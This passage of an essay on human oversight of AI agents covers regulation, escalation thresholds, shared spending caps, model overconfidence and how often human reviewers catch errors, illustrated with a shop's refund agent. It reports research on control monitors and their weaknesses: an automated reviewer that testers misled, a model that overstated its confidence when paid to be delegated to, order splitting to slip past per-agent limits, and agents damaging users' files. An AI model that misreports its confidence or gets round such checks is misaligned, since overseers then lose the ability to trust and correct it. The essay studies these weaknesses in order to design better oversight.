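Suppose the shop had bought such an agent for refunds and later used it to rank the applicants. While the agent handled refunds, nobody had to give it the logs or stop function of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, changing its purpose to recruitment makes the shop the provider of a high-risk system. The shop must then meet the design requirements and show through a conformity assessment that the system complies with the Act, even though it didn't build the agent and probably can't see inside it.

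The original supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system, but the Omnibus requires it to cooperate with the shop. It must supply the documentation needed to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. Legislators also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

A supplier can avoid the duty, however, by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general-purpose agents will presumably do this in their terms. This is fair to a supplier that never intended its system for recruitment, but it leaves the legal burden with a customer who may not realise that giving an agent one new instruction has changed the customer's legal role.

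Article 6(3) also exempts a system used in an Annex III area from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment that the system isn't high-risk and register the system. An agent that files applications by date might qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, such as an agent that ranks people by their personal characteristics.

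Lawmakers could instead have used a test based on IMDA's risk factors, which include whether an agent can change data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, whether it has access to external systems, and how much autonomy it has. By those measures, an agent that pays out refunds all day deserves attention even though retail is an ordinary business. But a test based on write access would also cover programming assistants and calendar agents, and a law that treated all of them as high-risk would impose heavy paperwork on a lot of harmless software. The EU's list of uses is narrower and easier to apply, but it omits a refund agent that could lose 20,000 dollars in an hour.

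### Data protection law and the Spanish guidance

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law most likely to affect the refund agent. It covers personal data whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agentic AI in February 2026. The guidance can't create new duties, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR, so companies in Spain have a strong reason to consider its views.

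Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to an approval rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. Even in those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

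Refusing a 50-dollar refund for a lamp may not be significant enough for the article to apply. It is more likely to apply if the shop bars a customer from all future refunds because the agent has marked her as a probable fraudster. Having an employee click "approve" may not exempt the shop. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to the shop if its employee nearly always follows the agent's fraud label.

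The GDPR has its own deadline for reporting incidents. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop must report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The shop doesn't have to report money lost through mistaken refunds under the GDPR, because losing money isn't a breach of personal data.

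### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Singapore launched its framework. Like the EU, South Korea concentrates its duties on certain uses, which it calls "high-impact" AI, including health care, energy, hiring and loan screening. Companies that provide high-impact AI must have people manage and supervise it. They must also have plans for managing risks, protecting users and explaining results as far as technically possible, and keep records of what they did to make the system safe and reliable.

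Human supervision is therefore legally required, but the Act itself doesn't specify whether a person must approve individual actions or have a way to stop the system. The government has issued a guideline on how to supervise. As in Japan, the practical detail is in guidance, but South Korea's guidance explains a legal duty.

The Act does little about the refund agent. Refunds aren't among the uses it names, and its duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They don't seem to apply to a firm that uses a purchased system only for internal work. The penalties are also mild compared with the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

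### The United States and the cybersecurity agencies

The US government has started with technical standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative's three parts are support for industry-led standards, work on open protocols for communication between agents, and research on security and agent identity. NIST plans to produce voluntary guidelines, and the initiative imposes no duties on approval, stopping, monitoring or logs. Its stated aim is to promote adoption and American leadership as well as safety.

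NIST's first steps were mostly requests for information. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) explains that NIST's AI centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, asked in January for ways to measure and improve agent security, with replies due by 9 March. The law firm Pillsbury describes listening sessions for finance, health care and education, and a separate concept paper on agent identity and authorisation.

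Several other controls depend on being able to identify each agent. If the shop's refund agent and a programmer use the same credential, nobody can tell from the payment log which of them issued a refund, and withdrawing the credential stops both. IMDA says current systems for checking identity usually assume a single individual, so they work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates further agents to help it. Until better standards exist, IMDA advises giving every agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

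National cybersecurity agencies have given more specific advice than NIST's initiative, though it is also voluntary. The Australian-led guidance covers approval and logs. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has a draft addendum on securing agents, and IMDA refers readers to it for a method called taint tracing, in which a team maps the whole workflow and tracks where untrusted data can travel. For the refund agent, the map would start at the customer's message and end at the payment tool, and the team could add a check at any step in between.

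### Binding rules or guidance?

The case for binding rules is strongest where an agent's mistakes harm other people rather than the company using it. The shop loses 50 dollars whenever its agent pays a refund it shouldn't, so it has good reason to watch for overpayments even without a law. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps money it owes the customer. The shop can follow voluntary guidance in good faith and still conclude that checking refusals isn't worth the staff time. The agent's mistakes can also harm the rejected job applicant, who can't see the ranking and has no contract with the agent's supplier.

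Binding rules also help companies that buy agents. IMDA advises them to ask suppliers for features such as limited credentials and logs of tool calls, and to consider another product or a narrower use if the supplier doesn't provide them. A small company has little bargaining power, but under the EU Act it can point to the supplier's legal duties, at least when the system is high-risk. Legislators also have precedents, since financial regulators already require trading firms to be able to shut down their algorithms.

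Supporters of guidance can argue that it is faster than law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its main oversight duties won't apply until more than three years later because the supporting standards weren't ready. IMDA revised its framework within four months. Guidance can also include concrete examples, such as Dayos's three tiers, that might be unsuitable as a rule for every company. And a mistaken recommendation does less damage than a mistaken law, which companies must obey until legislators change it.

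A weakness of this argument is that the companies that choose to read guidance are probably the ones already inclined to be careful. The case studies in IMDA's framework come from companies that volunteered them, so they aren't evidence of what other companies do.

Binding law is not necessarily more precise than guidance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers have their powers "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves companies nearly as much discretion as the Japanese ministries' advice to use human judgment "as appropriate". None of the EU provisions on oversight sets an amount above which a person must decide. Unlike the Japanese advice, however, EU law allows an authority to fine a company if it disagrees with the company's judgment.

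A working stop function, a log that the agent can't alter and a way for affected people to reach a human are good candidates for law, because they are worth having in almost any agent that acts on outsiders and their purpose doesn't vary much between businesses. Approval thresholds and the number of actions to review depend on the size of the possible loss, the agent's error rate and the available staff, so a figure in legislation would soon be wrong for most companies. Guidance suits them better, provided someone outside the company can ask how it chose its numbers.

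### The frameworks compared

In the table, "absent" means the framework doesn't name the control, even if a general duty might lead a company to adopt it. The Spanish row covers the GDPR article on automated decisions, the South Korean row covers the text of the Act but not its guidelines, and the US row covers the initiative as launched.

| Framework | Approval | Stopping | Monitoring | Logs | Review of completed actions |
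|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | Recommended for serious cases | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent, apart from regular log checks |
| Singapore: agent framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, with no set period | Recommended, with no sample size |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Absent, except binding for remote biometric identification | Binding | Binding | Binding, usually at least six months | Absent |
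| Spain: GDPR, Article 22 | Binding for some significant decisions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding in some cases, at the person's request |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, high-impact AI, from January 2026 | Absent | Absent | Binding, as human supervision | Absent, though safety documents are binding | Absent |
| United States: NIST initiative | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

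## Which actions should wait for a human?

An approval gate is most useful for actions that are rare, damaging when wrong and hard to undo. Few of an agent's actions fit that description, so a company has to sort them. Four tiers cover most cases: actions that run freely, actions that run immediately while a person is notified, actions that wait for approval, and forbidden actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an early version of the two strictest tiers. Operator, an agent that used a computer through its screen and cursor, refused some high-risk tasks and asked the user to confirm critical actions.

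For the online shop's refund agent, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The action runs and the audit log records it | Looking up one order; refunding 50 dollars for a lamp |
| With notice | The action runs and an employee gets a message | A third refund to the same customer in a month |
| Approval | The action waits for an employee | Refunding 900 dollars for a camera |
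| Forbidden | The surrounding software blocks the action | Paying any card except the one used for the order; changing the agent's own permissions |

A notice is only useful if the employee can still stop or reverse the action. The shop could hold such payments for an hour, which would give her time to object without making every customer wait for her approval.

### How to sort the actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each action first against a list of prohibited actions, then against a list of low-risk actions that may run, and sending whatever remains to a person. This way, no permission can override a prohibition, and an action that nobody foresaw waits for review.

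Most schemes start with how easily an action can be reversed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action this way, from reading data, which has no side effects, to creating further agents or giving them credentials, which expands what the whole system can do. It classes notifying a customer as hard to reverse. IMDA adds that a change becomes harder to undo once it triggers obligations to others, as a sale or contract does.

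The size of the loss matters too, because many irreversible actions are trivial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company graded past sessions of its programming agent on a scale from 0 to 10 that combines irreversibility with the size of the loss. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

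Even reading can be risky when the data is sensitive, because the shop can't retrieve customer addresses once an outsider has copied them. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore assigns a tier to each call, including its details, rather than to the tool. The same tool may look up one order or export every order, but only the lookup belongs in the free tier.

A new situation calls for caution because nobody has evidence of how the agent handles it. According to IMDA, Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a command fits a pattern the user has already allowed for fetching documentation but also writes an unexpected file.

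Effects on third parties are the easiest to overlook because the company may not bear the loss. For example, a shop that counts only its own losses will see no reason to review the refunds its agent refuses.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several of these properties in one rule. The agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Sending an email is irreversible, so if the shop applied the rule literally, an employee would have to review every email the refund agent writes, perhaps 10,000 a day. The shop needs a way to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of checking for it.

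### Deriving an escalation threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the shop always pays *c*, and it still loses *L* if the action is wrong and the reviewer misses the error. Review is therefore worthwhile when

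*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. The smallest loss worth reviewing is *c* / (*p* × *d*).

The refund agent is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors and each review costs 2 dollars, review is worthwhile only for refunds above 2 / (0.001 × 0.8) = 2,500 dollars. Reviewing the 900-dollar camera refund prevents an average loss of 72 cents, which is less than the review costs. By this calculation, the shop's 200-dollar threshold is far too low. It would be right if about 1.25 percent of refunds around 200 dollars were wrong, which is possible, since expensive goods probably attract more fraud than cheap ones.

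In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule, that an agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 − *c*/*L*. They assume that the only loss from escalating is the person's time, which is the same as setting *d* to 1. For the shop, a perfect reviewer would lower the threshold to 2,000 dollars.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer never blocks a correct refund. Suppose she blocks 1 percent of them, and each mistake costs the shop 20 dollars in complaints and lost business. That adds about 20 cents to the cost of a review and raises the threshold to about 2,750 dollars.

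The result changes much more if the employee decides the case from scratch instead of checking the agent's decision. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models this arrangement, with a junior agent that can hand its task to a senior one. If the shop's employee is right 99 percent of the time and the agent 99.9 percent, handing over the case increases the expected loss, no matter how large the refund is. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence that the agent lacked or misread, such as damage in the customer's photograph that doesn't match the claim.

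### What follows from a weak reviewer

If the reviewer catches only 30 percent of errors, the threshold rises to about 6,700 dollars. In a test by Anthropic, people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and at that rate the threshold would be about 14,700 dollars.

A worse reviewer justifies fewer reviews because the formula only compares the cost of a review with its benefit, and a weak review has little benefit. This does not make the actions any safer. On a 10,000-dollar refund, the expected loss is 10 dollars, and a reviewer with a 30 percent catch rate removes 3 dollars of it. The review is worth its cost but leaves 7 dollars of expected loss.

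Preventing large losses therefore requires a control that doesn't rely on the reviewer's attention. For example, the payment system could hold the refund for an expensive camera until the warehouse has scanned the returned item.

Adding reviews can also make each review less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's reliability as falling when escalations accumulate, so the best threshold for escalation depends on their workload. An organization that lowers its threshold to be safe may catch fewer of its largest errors, because the reviewer sees them among hundreds of harmless requests.

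### Where the formula fails

The shop's estimate of *p*, 1 in 1,000, is an average over all decisions and may not hold for large refunds, where errors matter most. Even if an employee has carefully checked 300 large refunds without finding an error, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing no errors in 300 refunds (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). An error rate of 1 percent would lower the threshold from 2,500 dollars to 250. A limit of 200 dollars is a reasonable precaution for a new agent, and the shop can raise it as it gathers evidence.

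Fraudsters can change *p* as well. Once they notice that claims for 199 dollars go through without human review, they have a reason to keep their false claims just below the limit.

The formula also treats every error as separate, although one unreviewed mistake can cause others. If the agent wrongly records that a customer has returned a lamp, it may rely on that record when handling her next claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to the calculation. In one of its examples, the expected harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, so no reviews would be worthwhile under the simple formula. Once the spread of errors is included, reviewing about a fifth of all actions is cheapest.

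Some losses are too large to judge by their expected cost. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million dollars has the same expected cost, 10 dollars, as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 dollars, but only the larger loss would close the shop. Other losses, such as publishing every customer's address, have no obvious price. Under the formula, actions that risk such losses would go to a reviewer, who would still miss some errors.

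### Prohibitions and cumulative caps

A fixed prohibition is safer than an approval gate for losses that a company can't bear or can't price. Anthropic's programming agent has a category of "hard denies" that its automatic checker is meant never to approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally, so nobody can do it by clicking "approve" out of habit.

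A blocked action does not have to end the task. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes replacing a risky action with a weaker one that records what the agent meant to do. Depending on the type of action, the software might draft it for a person to sign, work out the changes without making them, or only log the proposal.

Neither prohibitions nor approval gates stop many small, permitted actions from adding up to a large loss. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and the company could tolerate 250,000 dollars of unrecoverable exposure in a day. A price alert made buying attractive to all the agents at once. With limits only on individual agents, every purchase passed its check, yet the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, with exposure averaging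 2.4 times the tolerance. With 1,000 agents, exposure was 48 times the tolerance.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a running total that all the agents share. Before each purchase, trusted software outside the agents estimates how much of the money the company could not recover, reserves that amount, and refuses the purchase if the total would exceed the limit. This kept the exposure at about half the tolerance, whatever the number of agents. It also worked against order splitting, in which an attacker divides a big transfer into pieces small enough to pass individual limits. Those limits let through all of a $1.5 million transfer, whereas the shared total stopped it at $459,000. A circuit breaker that halted the agents after they had lost too much did worse, because the money was already gone.

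The shared total allowed all the routine purchases made before the price alert but only 14 percent of those the alert triggered, and some of the others may have been good business. It also depends on correctly estimating how much the company could recover, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler regard as the main unsolved problem. These results come from a simulation, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any company that checks payments one at a time.

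*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, limits each payment as well as the rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. It includes pending payments in those totals and reserves each amount in a single step, so that two payments made at the same moment can't both pass the check against the same remaining money.

The refund shop has to choose the period of its cap carefully. Suppose the agent normally pays 80 percent of claims, or about 400,000 dollars a day, and a fault makes it pay all of them. A daily cap of 450,000 dollars would stop the agent only after more than 21 hours, when it had wrongly paid out about 90,000 dollars. The equivalent hourly cap of 18,750 dollars would stop it within the hour, after about 3,750 dollars of wrong payments, provided that payments stay suspended until someone investigates. But an hourly cap would also halt the agent during a legitimate rush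 of returns after Christmas, so the shop would have to adjust the cap for the season.

### Why an agent's own confidence is a weak guide

A company that doesn't know *p* could ask the agent how sure it is and escalate the doubtful cases. The evidence from agents at work is mostly discouraging, although this method is easy to do and would adapt to each case.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. They had a second agent, built on the same model, inspect the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73 percent and the true success rate was 35 percent. The corresponding figures were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

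The estimates for successes and failures were much alike. Given one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate only 51 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would achieve 50 percent. This is harder to deal with than uniform overconfidence, which a company could correct by subtracting a fixed amount. Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but it didn't help GPT distinguish good code from bad.

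Overconfidence persists in newer models. In a test of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Under normal conditions, those answers averaged 98.5 percent confidence but were right 83 percent of the time. If the refund agent had the same gap between confidence and accuracy, the shop would calculate a threshold of about 167 dollars from the stated confidence, while the true error rate would give a threshold of about 15 dollars.

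The direction of the error also varies between models. *AgentTime* (2026) found that, in programming tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50 percent, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. A correction that suits one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement. The same is true of corrections to a model's willingness to escalate. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate at an accuracy of about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91 percent.

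*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, so the problem was the estimates.

Incentives can distort the confidence a model reports even when it has accurate information. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, but it still reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. A refund agent earns no fees, but Arghal and colleagues point out that training on human feedback can unintentionally create similar pressures.

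Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence can be informative. On the plain questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was about as accurate as a human tester's. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents' confidence useful for ranking cases, though not as a probability. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) made a small model's confidence more informative by rewarding it according to real outcomes. The agent learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

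The facts of the case may be a better basis for escalation than the model's stated confidence. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 400 invented healthcare cases. A rule based only on stated confidence did not help. A rule that also looked for missing information, contradictions and signs of danger cut missed escalations from 32–97 percent to 12–24 percent, and including confidence in it did not consistently help. But the rule's detectors searched for particular phrases, and they missed every phrase the researchers reworded. The shop can partly avoid this weakness by checking database fields, such as whether the courier has recorded a delivery.

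The shop can still add a review when the agent's confidence is low, but high confidence shouldn't be a reason to skip one, particularly since a customer who tricks the agent into accepting a false claim may also raise its confidence.

### How much autonomy to allow

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They reviewed claims about agents in research, news and marketing, and compared benefits and risks for fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

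They object only to fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They ask for reliable ways to override agents and clear boundaries on what agents may do, but don't insist that a person approve every step. The refund agent is semi-autonomous on their scale because it chooses its own steps but people chose its five tools.

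The case against step-by-step approval comes largely from companies that sell programming agents. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users of OpenAI's Codex reacted to frequent approval requests by turning off the restrictions. Others wrote rules so broad that they allowed almost anything, or approved commands they didn't understand. Long tasks also stalled whenever nobody was there to answer.

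OpenAI instead lets a programming agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and has a second AI agent approve or reject any action that reaches outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 reached outside, and each would previously have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected 7. In the seven rejected cases, the programming agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

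Under the escalation formula, automated review is attractive because it costs so little. If a review cost the shop 2 cents and caught 90 percent of errors, it would be worthwhile for any refund above about 22 dollars, including the one for the lamp. OpenAI's reviewer caught about 90 percent of overeager actions in tests, but those were artificial programming cases. Testers also found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

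OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. Still, their argument is a fair challenge to Mitchell and colleagues, who give reasons to value human control but don't measure how well people exercise it when they face hundreds of requests. Neither company argues for removing people entirely. Anthropic made automatic review the default for many of its customers in August 2026, but still advises them to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

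People still disagree about whether humans are in control when they write the rules and can stop the agent but see only three in every 10,000 actions. I would accept that arrangement for the refund agent, because it has few tools and a cap can limit its losses.

Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case against an agent that writes its own code to reach the payment system. Nobody could list that agent's possible actions in advance to sort them into tiers, so the only dependable limits would be the ones its sandbox and credentials impose.

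## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but not enough for a company to rely on them alone. In experiments from 2026, they caught between 14 and 76 percent of mistakes, depending on what went wrong and what the approval screen showed. Data from everyday use show how people treat approval requests, but not what share of mistakes they catch, because nobody knows how many got through.

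### What people do with approval requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to a later count that Anthropic published in August 2026. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to say no when asked for their opinion, whereas requests to run a command can come hundreds of times a day.

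Many people skip some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

As users gain experience, they use automatic approval more and also interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. Its own breakdown of interruptions only partly supports that interpretation. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.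 Their repeated approvals may therefore come from habit, tiredness or hurry rather than growing trust. Each explanation is probably true of some users.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because the ability to step in is what matters. This approach suits programming, where a developer can test the result and restore the old version. Anthropic concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. The approach works less well for the online shop's refund agent, because the money has left before anyone can intervene.

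*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 bug reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. People report damage but not uneventful approvals, so these counts don't measure how often review fails.

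### Code review under a doubled workload

Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague checks before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

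Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

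Yet the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence that the company didn't have a sudden surge in broken code, but weak evidence about the quality of review. Defects may go unnoticed, or a team may fix them with a new change instead of a revert. Code that works but is hard to maintain doesn't cause reverts. Moreover, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, and their share fell only because all pull requests per developer rose more, to 1.8 times.

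A flat revert rate has several possible explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught the problems people no longer looked for, people may have skipped review only for harmless changes, or human review may never have prevented many reverts. He and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and they say their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability.

The shop would face the same problem if it judged its reviewers by how many refunds it later took back. Customers rarely report a refund that is 50 dollars too high, so that number could stay flat even if the reviewers stopped reading.

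*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were likewise no less likely to get a human review than comparable changes by the same author in the same month. Volume therefore seems to explain the decline better than any special trust in AI-written code. An open-source study, *On Autopilot?* (2026), points more towards lax standards. Most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than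 those from core members.

### Experiments with known mistakes

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes only if they know where the mistakes are. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automatic checker.

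Reviewers did better when the task was to produce working code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their certainty that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

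Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason for the shop to choose reviewers who know refunds well over those who know AI well.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, but the rate varied a lot by action. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a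 traveller might be glad of the phone call.

A display that helps people find an agent's errors faster may not help them judge its work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people working with an agent that browses the web. In the first, people and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that three items were in the shopping basket, when there were only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Such a process can still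 produce a wrong answer, for example if a refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and checks the delivery date, but misreads the date.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But it also narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen, so they noticed less of the rest of the page.

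### Automation bias and fading attention

Human-factors researchers were studying automation bias decades before language models. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, summarises their findings, drawing on Skitka and colleagues (1999) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). The researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it. A shop employee makes an error of omission if she overlooks a strange claim because the agent didn't flag it, and an error of commission if she approves the 900-dollar camera refund on the agent's recommendation although the photograph shows a different camera. Experts are susceptible too. Training reduces some of the bias, but it persists even when people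 are explicitly told to verify the system's output.

Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying difficulty as one of the "ironies of automation", in which a company automates a task because the machine does it better than people, then asks people to check the machine. Their skills fade because they no longer do the task themselves. An employee who used to decide refunds all day has learned to spot false claims, a skill her successor may never acquire.

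Attention also declines over time, especially when the system is usually right. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar effect after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the alertness a failure produces may not last long.

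Conditions at the shop would be worse because mistakes would be much rarer than in any of the experiments. If 300 refunds a day exceed the 200-dollar threshold and 1 in 1,000 of those is wrong, the reviewer would see a mistake about once every three days, after approving roughly a thousand correct refunds.

### When an oversight rule makes things worse

Green argues that requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found three approaches to oversight. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that people be free to override the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

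He thinks none of them works. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they override the right decisions, and the evidence is that they often don't. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overruled an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies on meaningful oversight usually require the reviewer to understand the system, but studies have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

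The rule does harm because officials who believe that a person will catch the errors can adopt a system they would otherwise consider too unreliable, then blame that person when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had only worked with the system that the chief and the companies had chosen to use.

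The same thing could easily happen at the shop. If a false camera claim gets through, the approval record will show the employee's name, but not that someone else bought the agent, set the threshold and gave her 300 cases a day.

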